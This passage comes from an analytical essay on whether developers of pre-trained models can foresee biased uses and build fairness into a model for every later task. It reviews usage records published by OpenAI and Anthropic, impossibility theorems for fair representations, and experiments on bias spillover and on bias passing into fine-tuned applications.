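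OpenAI has described larger usage records than Anthropic has. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million messages by task. The messages came from 973 organisations, six months after each had adopted OpenAI's business product. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and large shares did legal work or financial and tax tasks. The financial tasks were much more common in finance and insurance than in other industries.

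Developers can see sensitive uses in these records. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) covers Codex, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks. Between February and August 2026, its weekly users at business customers grew 41-fold in recruiting and 108-fold in legal work, compared with 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI does not give the starting numbers, which may have been tiny, and a recruiter might be writing job advertisements rather than rejecting applicants. But the company almost certainly knows that recruiters use its products.

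Anthropic publishes comparable studies of its model Claude. In its June report on economic use, Anthropic (2026) sorted the outputs of conversations into more than 30 types and found that medical questions and requests for investment advice become more common at weekends. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups used its usage data to investigate their own questions. A group at Stanford examined roughly 250,000 conversations and found that in more than half, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) covers another study, from 5 November, based on 207,049 sessions.

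These records also weaken the claim that developers will find only what they already suspect. Anthropic acknowledges that conventional safety tests "rely on knowing what to look for in advance". Its analysis tool, first called Clio, groups conversations by topic, so it can reveal uses that nobody had listed. Developers may still be surprised by a use, but they can learn about it before long.

The records mostly describe users and tasks, which are only part of a context of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which now runs to September 2026, breaks down messages by users' self-reported age and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. Both categories describe the person typing. If that person is a recruiter, the applicants appear only as text in the messages.

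The classification is also coarse. "Documentation" could cover a printer manual or the file used to justify someone's dismissal. Anthropic's tool has Claude answer a question about every conversation, and researchers see only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

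Software that deployers build themselves is a bigger gap. Chatterji and colleagues exclude use through OpenAI's programming interface and companies' internal tools, and they do not measure what happens to the work afterward. An automated system for screening applicants would probably run through that interface, so the study leaves out the most worrying kind of use. Anthropic does sample such traffic, but only the part that goes directly through its own service.

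Developers that release weights see far less of how their models are used. The company that ran the proprietary model for LinkedIn would have received prompts full of profiles and job advertisements, while Alibaba would have received nothing from LinkedIn's fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5. Alibaba can read what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about usage and assume that its own users do similar things. That assumption is reasonable for common tasks but may be wrong for sensitive ones, because deployers that don't want outside companies to see their data have a reason to choose a model they can run themselves.

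The second premise therefore describes Alibaba's position fairly well. It is only partly true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which know a good deal about the tasks people use their models for but little about the decisions that follow.

### Listing the uses that matter most

The third premise is correct if the aim is to list every use. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude's website and app in November 2025. In its next report, Anthropic (2026) put the figure at 19%, so use is spreading out. Chatterji and colleagues also found many messages that fit none of their main categories.

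Adapting a model to one purpose does not necessarily prevent other uses. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but Ganguli and colleagues report that players found inputs that made it discuss any topic they liked.

But frequency is a poor guide to what a developer should test. Suppose that people use a model for purpose i nᵢ times, that bias changes the result in a share bᵢ of those cases, and that each changed result does harm hᵢ on average. The total harm is then

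H = Σ nᵢ bᵢ hᵢ

For recipes, n is very large and h is close to zero. For loan decisions, n is much smaller and h may be a family's chance of buying a home. The developer wants to test the uses for which n × h is large. If it sells access, it can estimate n roughly from its records. It can judge h roughly from common knowledge, and the test measures b.

Developers can easily foresee biased uses in hiring, credit, education and medicine without imagining every possible context. These were areas of concern long before language models existed, and European law already has a list of high-risk uses.

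Ganguli and colleagues provide a good example of such a test, although they offer it as evidence for the opposite view. They asked whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, though they believed that nobody should use the models for this and that few people, if any, did. A public data set covers more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with risk scores from the commercial program COMPAS and a record of who reoffended. Earlier researchers had written short descriptions of the defendants for human volunteers to judge, and Ganguli and colleagues gave these descriptions to language models of several sizes.

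The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. A false positive here is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they do not. When the description left out race, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.5 times the rate for white defendants. When it included race, the ratio was 2.21, worse than the 1.92 for COMPAS.

With race included, the language model's false positive rates were more unequal than COMPAS's by ratio but less unequal by difference, and they were lower for both groups. The language model's rates were 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. (These rates imply a ratio of about 2.4, rather than the published 2.21.) COMPAS's rates were 45% and 24%, a gap of 21 points.

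Ganguli and colleagues treat the result as a warning that harmful abilities can appear unnoticed as models grow. The warning has some merit, because the ratio began to climb only at around 12 billion weights, and a test on a smaller model would have missed it. But a developer could have run the same test, since the use was notorious, the data were public and the finished model was available. The researchers caution, however, that data sets like this one contain errors and biases of their own, and that no one can determine real effects from them without knowledge of the surrounding justice system.

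OpenAI made a similar attempt with CLIP and surveillance, which it chose because the subject is socially sensitive. Radford and colleagues tested the model on 515 images from surveillance cameras. It picked the right description of the scene 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the options included a close alternative, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one. In a separate test, it correctly named the celebrity in a photograph 59.2% of the time when choosing from 100 names. The researchers foresaw a use and estimated roughly how well CLIP would perform, but they did not establish whether it would misidentify some groups more than others. The celebrity photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, and the researchers could not control for race, gender or age.

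A short list of uses has limits because each use covers many situations. "Hiring" includes nurses in Manila and warehouse staff in Ohio, but any test has to use particular jobs, applicants and prompts. In the reoffending test, the ratio was 1.5 or 2.21 depending on whether race was mentioned, which a deployer would decide. Researchers have run tests of this kind on hiring, and how well the results predict what happens in use is an empirical question.

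Some harmful uses will also look harmless to the developer. If a landlord asks a model to summarize tenants' letters and then uses the summaries to decide whom to evict, the developer's records will probably show only the summarizing. No list of high-stakes uses would identify this case, and a classifier that sorts messages by task might not either.

### What a developer can foresee

The argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that a developer cannot anticipate every application in which its model will be biased. It also usually cannot work out how much harm a bias does in a particular application, because the deployer knows more about who is affected and what happens after the model produces its output. But a developer can anticipate faults that would be wrong in almost any application, and the main kinds of decision in which errors do serious harm. It can test the model for those faults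 and on those kinds of decision before release.

Biased uses are therefore impossible in principle to foresee in only a small class of cases, such as when bias appears because society changes later. A developer that missed the landlord's summaries can fairly say there were too many uses to check, but that defence is weak if it never tested how its model ranks job applicants.

The type of release makes less difference here than it did to the second premise. Alibaba can run the same hiring test on a finished model as OpenAI can. It will learn less after release and cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded, so it has more reason to run the test first.

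## Whether one model can be made fair for every later task

If a developer could build fairness into its model once, for everyone, it wouldn't have to foresee how people will use the model. Researchers have pursued this idea for over a decade, mostly with models far simpler than today's. They work on the representation, the encoded form of the data that a model passes to whatever others build on top of it. In CLIP, for instance, a photograph's representation is the list of numbers the model computes from it.

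As early as 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues hoped that anyone could use a suitably cleaned representation "in a blackbox fashion to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) quotes this passage and proves that no representation can do this in general, though the proofs do not rule out weaker guarantees.

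### Hiding the group from an adversary

The usual way to make a representation fair is to hide which group each person belongs to. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, imagine a company that sells encoded personal records to prediction firms. Some of these firms care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. Like the developer of a pre-trained model, the company can't control what its customers predict.

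The seller trains two programs against each other. An encoder turns each record into a representation, and an adversary guesses the person's group from the result. Training rewards the encoder for keeping information that helps prediction and penalises it when the adversary guesses well. The adversary's score is

score = Pr(guess 0 | A = 0) + Pr(guess 1 | A = 1) − 1

A score of 0 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that the adversary is always right.

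The best possible adversary's score limits how far any classifier built on the representation can depart from demographic parity. Suppose a deployer's classifier accepts 52% of group 0 and 31% of group 1, like the equal-error rule in the earlier example. An adversary could copy it, guessing group 0 for everyone the classifier accepts and group 1 for everyone it rejects. These guesses would be right for 52% of group 0 and 69% of group 1, which gives a score of 0.52 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.21. This equals the gap in acceptance rates, and the best adversary scores at least as high. So if the best adversary scores only 0.05, no deployer can build a classifier on the representation with a gap of more than 5 percentage points, even deliberately.

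This result requires no knowledge of the deployer's task, so the hope looks justified for demographic parity. Madras and colleagues prove a similar limit for equalized odds, but their adversary must also receive the true value Y for each person, and Y depends on the task. A developer that doesn't know whether its customers will predict loan defaults or job performance can't supply Y.

### When the population changes

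Even the limit on demographic parity holds only if the deployer's population resembles the one on which the developer measured the adversary's score. Lechner and Ben-David call a representation adversarially fair if every classifier that relies on it alone is fair. They prove that, under demographic parity, a representation can be adversarially fair for all populations only if it encodes everyone identically, which makes it useless.

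*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David, Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2021) gives a short proof that a representation cannot guarantee equal acceptance rates across groups if it encodes at least two people differently. A deployer can use that difference to build a classifier that accepts some people and rejects others. There must then be a person it accepts in one group and a person it rejects in the other. If everyone in the first group resembles the accepted person and everyone in the second resembles the rejected person, the classifier accepts all of the first group and none of the second.

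Lechner and Ben-David use the example of a bank to illustrate the problem. The developer's data contain 10,000 people from group 0 and 20,000 from group 1, while a local branch has 80 applicants from group 0 and 37 from group 1. They argue that the ratio relevant to fairness is 80 to 37, which the developer could not have known.

The conclusion is right, but the problem is a change in who applies from each group, rather than in the ratio between the groups. Demographic parity compares the groups' acceptance rates, so changing their relative sizes doesn't affect it as long as each group contains the same mix of people. Changing that mix can violate it. Suppose the representation records only whether someone has a steady income, and half of each group does in the developer's data. Every classifier that uses this representation then satisfies demographic parity on that data. But suppose the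 branch is next to a factory that mostly employs people from group 0. Of its applicants, 60 of the 80 from group 0 have a steady income, against 12 of the 37 from group 1. A rule that lends to people with a steady income now accepts 75% of group 0 and 32% of group 1.

Lechner and Ben-David acknowledge that the worst case in the proof is unlikely, but they expect almost any shift to have some effect. The size of the shift also limits the damage. Within each group, some share of people would need a different encoding to turn the developer's population into the deployer's, and the gap can grow by at most the sum of the two shares. At the branch they are 25% and 18%, which add up to the whole gap of 43 points. A developer could therefore offer a guarantee for populations close to its own. This is little help for a model trained on web text, because there is no defined population to start from.

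Small samples also add noise. Even if a rule accepts half of each group in the long run, a branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other will see their acceptance rates differ by at least 10 percentage points about a third of the time.

### Two tasks, one representation

Equalized odds can fail even when the population stays the same, though a single task has a trivial solution. If the developer somehow knows who will repay a loan, it can give the deployer only that fact about each person. The deployer can then accept the people who will repay, the people who won't, everyone or no one. In each case the error rates are the same in both groups.

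The trouble starts when there is another task. Lechner and Ben-David prove that no representation can meet all of these conditions:

- Every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for one task.
- Every classifier built on it also satisfies equalized odds for a different task.
- It contains enough information for a perfect classifier for each task.

The theorem applies whenever the groups have different shares of qualified people for at least one of the tasks and the tasks are not exact opposites.

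Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, and an employer wants to predict who will do well in a job. Both use the same representation of the same 200 people, 100 in group 0 and 100 in group 1. In group 0, 60 people would repay a loan, compared with 30 in group 1, while 50 people in each group would do well in the job. The representation allows a perfect loan classifier, so the employer can use that classifier too, perhaps assuming that people who repay their debts are reliable. The table shows how it performs as a hiring rule.

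| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers accepted | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Poor workers accepted | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |

The classifier makes no mistakes about loans, so it satisfies equalized odds for the bank. When used for hiring, it rejects 20% of the good workers in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1.

With different numbers, the loan classifier would be fair for hiring, but the hiring classifier would be unfair for lending. Suppose 80 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1 would do well in the job, and the loan classifier accepts 70% of good workers and 20% of poor ones in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If the bank uses the perfect hiring classifier, it will reject 7% of the reliable borrowers in group 0 and 53% of those in group 1.

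The proof shows why this is unavoidable. If the loan classifier is fair for hiring, good workers repay loans at the same rate in both groups, and so do bad workers. If the hiring classifier is fair for loans, reliable borrowers are equally likely to be good workers in both groups, and so are unreliable borrowers. These conditions can all hold only if every combination of borrower and worker type is equally common in both groups, which means the groups don't differ in either qualification.

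The 2021 version of the proof did not account for tasks that are exact opposites. If everyone who repays loans were a poor worker and everyone else a good one, the loan classifier would be wrong about every job applicant. Its error rates would be 100% in both groups, which technically satisfies equalized odds.

### Malicious, careless and fair-minded deployers

These theorems concern very demanding guarantees, which must cover every classifier anyone could build, including one that a malicious deployer builds to discriminate. In the example, an employer who honestly tries to predict job performance can build the perfect hiring classifier, and a classifier that makes no errors satisfies equalized odds. So the theorem about two tasks doesn't show that ordinary deployers will be unfair.

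Lechner and Ben-David also define a weaker property, under which only the most accurate classifiers have to be fair. The 2021 version adds another property for deployers who want to be fair, which requires only that the representation allow some classifier that is both fair and reasonably accurate. Extra information in the representation gives deployers more classifiers to choose from, so it can only help these deployers, but it can also only help malicious ones discriminate. A developer that doesn't know its customers has to decide which kind of deployer to design for.

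Designing a pre-trained language model to guard against malicious users makes little sense. In the scenario Madras and colleagues describe, customers see only the encoded records. An employer who uses a language model normally has the applicants' résumés too, and can discriminate by reading the names. A cleaned representation might still protect applicants from careless employers, but the theorems don't settle whether it does, so that has to be tested with experiments on reducing bias before adaptation.

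### How much fairness a developer can promise

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, asked what a developer can promise for unknown tasks if the population doesn't shift and approximate fairness is good enough. Their answer depends on two coefficients. Let Z be the representation, and let d be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Then

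α = d(Z given A = 0, Z given A = 1)

β = 1 − d(Z given Y = 0, Z given Y = 1)

The fairness coefficient α is the best score an adversary can get when guessing the group from the representation, so a low α means the group is hard to guess. The discriminativeness coefficient β is 1 minus the best possible score for guessing the target Y from the representation, so a low β means Y is easy to guess.

Shen and colleagues prove that, for each of seven measures of unfairness,

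unfairness ≤ C × max(α, β)

The constant C depends on the measure, the sizes of the groups and the share of qualified people in each. The measures include the gap in acceptance rates, which cannot exceed α, and the gaps in both error rates. To find the exact limits, Shen and colleagues search for the most unfair combination of population and classifier that a given α and β allow. They show that this apparently infinite search reduces to a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with only 32 variables for the gaps in error rates.

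The bound makes sense intuitively, because a malicious employer who wants to reject qualified people from one group needs information that separates them from qualified people in the other. If the representation hides the group and contains almost nothing except what predicts the target, the employer has little such information to use.

The coefficients can't both be zero when the groups differ in qualification. Take the groups with 60 and 30 qualified people out of 100. If α is 0, every rule accepts the same share of both groups. The best such rule accepts 60 people from each, which includes all 90 qualified people but also 30 of the 110 unqualified ones, so β is at least 30/110, or 0.27. Shen and colleagues' result is consistent with Lechner and Ben-David's, since perfect fairness and perfect prediction are possible together only if the groups are equally qualified.

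They tried the method on US census records, hiding each person's sex and leaving the income data out of the training. Then they built classifiers to predict who earned at least $50,000. The table compares an ordinary representation with their fairest one. Balanced accuracy averages the rates of correct guesses for the two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%.

| | Ordinary | Cleaned | Guaranteed limit after cleaning |
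|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy in guessing sex | 84.6% | 57.3% | – |
| Balanced accuracy in predicting income | 81.1% | 68.1% | – |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 17.7 points | 2.9 points | 14.6 points |
| Gap in acceptance of high earners | 9.6 points | 3.8 points | 100 points |

Cleaning reduced both gaps considerably, but it also substantially reduced accuracy. The guaranteed limit on the gap among high earners is 100 points, the largest gap possible, so it guarantees nothing. Shen and colleagues admit that some of their worst-case limits aren't very useful.

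A guarantee can also be misleading if it is tested only against a weak adversary. Shen and colleagues trained a face recognition model to hide gender. A simple adversary, logistic regression, predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, but a more flexible one, a support vector machine, reached 75.7%. Balanced accuracy equals ½ + α/2 for the best adversary, so a developer who had tried only logistic regression would have estimated α at about 0.05, when it was at least 0.51.

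Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, deal with a different risk, that a developer underestimates the gap because its sample happens to look fair. The developer chooses the largest gap in acceptance rates it will tolerate and the confidence it wants. It trains a representation and an adversary, then tests them on held-out data. If the test can't show with that confidence that the gap is within the limit, the method returns no representation. In experiments on three data sets, six competing methods either broke the limit with a probability of at least 10% or predicted less accurately. But the proof still assumes the best possible adversary and a deployer whose data come from the same population as the developer's.

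Shen and colleagues' guarantees are weak for any task that the representation predicts poorly. They argue that this matters little because predictions for such tasks can't be accurate and so are unlikely to be used in practice. That seems optimistic, since American courts have used COMPAS, which was right about 66% of the time in the data from Broward County.

### From encoded records to language models

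Hiding a person's group is harder in text than in a table of records. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that she visited Brazil. Even deleting every explicit mention wouldn't be enough, because language models can infer an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts.

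They argue more broadly that a general-purpose model would need to be fair for every combination of population, use and sensitive attribute, even though these combinations have different requirements. A lender may want to exclude gender from its decisions, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Someone writing an email about a conflict between men and women at work also needs a model that understands gender. A developer that removed this information to protect borrowers would make the model worse for patients. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some context would leave the model with little useful information for any task.

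Google's Gemini made this kind of mistake in February 2024, when it varied the race and gender of people in its images even if users asked for soldiers and politicians from historical settings where almost all were men of European descent. Such variety is sensible when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, but it made these images inaccurate. Outsiders had little information about how Gemini produced the images, so they couldn't confirm that a general correction for bias was the cause.

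Anthis and colleagues conclude that general fairness is impossible for a language model. They rely partly on the 2021 theorem about changing populations, but acknowledge that they did not develop their own claims mathematically. They also leave open how far a model could satisfy the measures of fairness, and whether new definitions might avoid the obstacles. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for what they show, although their examples make a good case that no single correction will suit every use. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) extends the mathematical limits from classification to regression and generative modelling, but a general theorem doesn't establish how unfair a particular language model has to be.

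Lechner and Ben-David assume that the developer fixes the representation before anyone knows the task. A language model may be able to get around this restriction because, unlike older representations, it receives a description of the task in its prompt. It could in principle use gender when helping a doctor and ignore it when helping a lender. Anthis and colleagues hope that models will eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in the context at hand, and they cite impressive results from simply telling models to avoid harmful outputs. But they caution that a model put in charge of fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

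The instruction also works only if the deployer describes the context truthfully. An honest lender can benefit from it, but a lender that wants to discriminate can also tell the model it is a clinic and get the output meant for doctors as well as the one meant for lenders. The two outputs together amount to a single fixed representation, so the theorem applies again.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

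Most products combine a pre-trained model with other models, rules and data. Even if each part is fair, the whole may not be, a point that Anthis and colleagues credit to Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento (2019). Suppose job applicants have to pass two models, one that screens résumés and one that marks a written test. Each model passes 50 of the 100 applicants from each group, so each satisfies demographic parity. In group 0, the two models pass mostly the same people, and 40 applicants pass both. In group 1, the models pass mostly different people, and only 10 pass both. The combined system therefore fails demographic parity.

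The same thing can happen with the information that goes into a single classifier. Lechner and Ben-David prove that two features can each be harmless alone but allow complete discrimination when combined. Suppose the developer's representation gives everyone a 0 or a 1, the deployer's own records do the same, and both values are equally common in each group. If the two numbers match for everyone in group 0 and differ for everyone in group 1, neither number alone gives any information about a person's group, but the two together determine it. A developer can't test for this because it doesn't have the deployer's records.

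### Reducing one bias and worsening others

Developers can also cause problems within a single model, because training that reduces one bias may affect others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested this on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, three language models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 3,847 gender questions from the BBQ test, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. They then tested the models on gender questions they had held back and on all of BBQ's questions about other attributes, such as age, race and disability.

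Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. It fell only on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown". Questions about physical appearance were the only category where all three models got significantly worse. The table shows the percentage of these questions they answered correctly.

| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Answer in the text, before | Answer in the text, after |
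|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 75.6 |

One plausible explanation is that the training made the models more likely to name a person, which is the right response only when the text supplies the answer.

Paraschou and colleagues call this bias spillover, but it helped more often than it harmed. On ambiguous questions, accuracy rose in 19 of the 27 combinations of a model and an attribute that the training had not targeted. It fell by a statistically significant amount in five: physical appearance in all three models, and disability and sexual orientation in Llama. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of bias. When the correct answer is "unknown" and a model picks a person instead, the answer counts as an error whether or not that person is the stereotyped one.

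The published figures also contain mistakes. One p-value appears as 1.611, although p-values can't exceed 1, and two of Qwen's scores on ambiguous questions are inconsistent with its overall scores. The figures for physical appearance are consistent, so the main finding probably stands.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for the same effect more widely. In 160 experiments, they applied four techniques, ranging from prompt instructions to weight changes, to ten models with up to seven billion weights. Each experiment targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks.

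These scores combine two things. StereoSet, the test they used, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one, and how often it prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one. The combined score is

relevance × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where S is the percentage of stereotyped choices and 50 is ideal. A model with a relevance of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a technique lowers S to 55 but relevance to 78, the score drops to 70, even though the model stereotypes less. Some of the 31.5% may therefore be damage to the model's general ability.

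Both experiments used small models and targeted one bias at a time. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (2026) describes a method that corrects several attributes together. When asked for a picture of a CEO, the original model mostly drew white, middle-aged men. After the correction, it drew a more even mix of genders, races and ages. This suggests spillover is partly avoidable, but the developer still has to choose which attributes to correct and what mix to aim for. Anthis and colleagues note that it is an open question whether search results for "CEO" should show the genders equally or in the proportions found among CEOs where the user lives.

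## Whether bias in a pre-trained model passes to the applications built on it

Theorems about representations prove limits on what a developer can guarantee, but only experiments can show how much bias an ordinary deployer's application inherits. These experiments compare bias in the pre-trained model (intrinsic bias) with bias in the application after the model is adapted (application bias).

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the theory that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pre-trained model carry over to the tasks for which people fine-tune it, and do further harm there. In a weaker version, the pre-trained model accounts for most but not all of the harm in applications.

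Bias transfer matters a lot to a developer that doesn't know how people will use its model. If bias in the model passes to the applications built on it, reducing that bias once helps every deployer. Otherwise, the developer could spend years removing stereotypes from the model without making hiring and lending tools any fairer.

### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues tested whether bias in a pre-trained model passes to the applications built on it. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in missing words. Even its large version has only 355 million weights, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but this is the experiment that later researchers have mostly disputed.

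The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. An employer might use such a classifier to find candidates, so they measured the share of people in each of 28 occupations that it identified correctly, comparing biographies that had originally used "she" with those that had used "he". The second task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, they measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned an identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

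To measure intrinsic bias about occupations, they gave RoBERTa sentences such as "she works as a nurse" and calculated

intrinsic bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability of the sentence with that pronoun, and π is the probability when a blank replaces the occupation. Dividing by π corrects for any general preference for one pronoun. A positive result means the occupation makes "she" more likely.

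The researchers then altered the intrinsic bias, fine-tuned the model again and checked whether application bias had changed too. They added random noise to RoBERTa's word representations, or used a debiasing technique that subtracts the part of each representation associated with gender. The most drastic change was to replace all the pre-trained weights with random ones.

Debiasing barely changed the application's bias. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even the model with no pre-training learned almost the same disparities from the biographies. Across occupations, its disparities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pre-trained model's, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

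For toxic comments, the same correlation was 0.64. Adding noise or skipping pre-training reduced the typical bias a little, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". This comparison is harder to interpret, because the model without pre-training was right only 67.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the pre-trained model.

Intrinsic and application bias were correlated across occupations in the unaltered RoBERTa, with a coefficient of 0.43. But web text and online biographies come from the same society, so both can contain a stereotype without one passing it to the other. Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate the two influences. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of recognition rates, in favour of people referred to as "she". A fall of 0.3 in the intrinsic bias towards "she", about what debiasing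 achieved for nurses, went with a tiny rise of 0.5% in that ratio, whereas the hypothesis that bias passes from the model to the application predicts a fall.

### Why balancing the fine-tuning data also failed

If the fine-tuning data caused most of the disparity, a deployer should be able to fix it by balancing the data. Steed and colleagues tried this by removing biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers of biographies with each pronoun. The disparities hardly changed, and their correlation with the original ones was 0.94.

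Balancing the data changes the number of biographies of each kind but not their content. Suppose male surgeons' biographies mostly describe operations, while female surgeons' also describe teaching. A classifier that relies on mentions of operations will miss more of the women, even if the data contain 500 biographies of each. The researchers had already removed the pronouns, so the classifier must have been relying on other words.

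They also tried deleting every toxic comment that mentioned an identity. A model without pre-training then lost almost all of the original pattern of bias, and the correlation fell to 0.09, but it stayed at 0.93 for the pre-trained model. The pre-trained model classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, although its fine-tuning data no longer contained the word. It had probably learned to associate the word with toxicity from insults on the web.

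This part of the experiment is evidence for bias transfer, despite the paper's title. The pre-trained model had the bias without the relevant comments, and a model without pre-training acquired it from a small number of them. Because either source was enough to produce the bias, removing it from one did little while the other remained.

### Mitigation that carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion two years earlier, also with RoBERTa, in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They added a stage between pre-training and the deployer's fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on a related task and penalised it for relying on words that name a group. They then discarded the part of the model that produces the final answer, and fine-tuned the rest on new data with no further measures against bias.

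The test used 77,000 artificial sentences that mention groups such as Muslims to evaluate hate speech classifiers. Each score below is the sum of the gaps between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. The classifiers for posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, each had their extra training stage on posts from the other site.

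| Final task | No extra stage | Extra stage, no mitigation | Extra stage with mitigation | Mitigation in the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Bias fell in both cases, but mostly because of additional training on hate speech rather than the mitigation. On Gab, the mitigation accounts for 1.8 points of the 7.8-point fall, which is less than the variation between training runs. It contributed more when both stages used posts from Gab, lowering the score from 17.7 to 10.0. Mitigation in the final task worked much better than in either of these cases.

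The method failed for gender stereotypes. Jin and colleagues trained a model to recognise occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On WinoBias, its accuracy score differed by 9.3 points between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it, compared with 8.0 points without the occupation training. Attempts to reduce several biases in one model gave mixed results. One combination of data sets reduced bias against both group names and African American dialect, but another did not.

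Where the method succeeded, the researchers knew roughly what the final task would be, because both stages involved detecting abuse. A developer of a general-purpose model would have to choose such tasks without knowing what its customers would use the model for.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A bias can survive fine-tuning simply because the new data never test it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pre-trained model scores applicants' photographs and details like this:

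score = 2 × (years of experience) − 1 × (headscarf)

where "headscarf" is 1 if the person wears one and 0 otherwise. Each step of training changes a weight by

change = −η × (prediction − correct answer) × input

where η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. If nobody in the deployer's data wears a headscarf, that input is always 0, and so is the change to its weight. The deployer can train for as long as it likes and the −1 will still be there when the first applicant with a headscarf arrives.

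Neural networks are more complicated because their weights affect one another, but Salman and colleagues found that bias also passed from pre-trained to fine-tuned image classifiers. They trained a model on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on photographs of cats and dogs without people. The presence of a person still strongly affected the fine-tuned model's choice between "dog" and "cat".

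The effect also occurred with standard models that nobody had tampered with. Classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After the researchers fine-tuned these classifiers on different images that included no tennis balls, pasting a yellow circle onto a picture still changed their answers. Models trained only on the new images did not have this weakness, so it must have come from pre-training.

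Whether bias passes to an application also depends on how much of the model the deployer retrains. One form of fine-tuning saves compute by retraining only the last layer and freezing the rest of the network. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way after it had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones. The association persisted even when the new data contained equal numbers of men and women, young and old. In a separate experiment, they planted an artificial association with a yellow square, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor, and then added the square evenly across the new data. Retraining the last layer did not fully remove the association, but retraining the whole network did.

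### Correcting an inherited bias with a few more images

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) always retrained the whole network. They made a biased model by pre-training it to tell men from women, and compared it with three models pre-trained on less gendered features, such as whether someone is wearing a hat. They fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise 11 attributes, and measured the difference between women's and men's false positive rates.

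The biased model produced a larger difference for four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. For the other seven, it did no worse than the most biased of the three comparison models. Bias was more likely to be inherited when an attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new data or was harder to see than gender. More data reduced the inherited bias. The choice of pre-trained model stopped mattering after about 512 images for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

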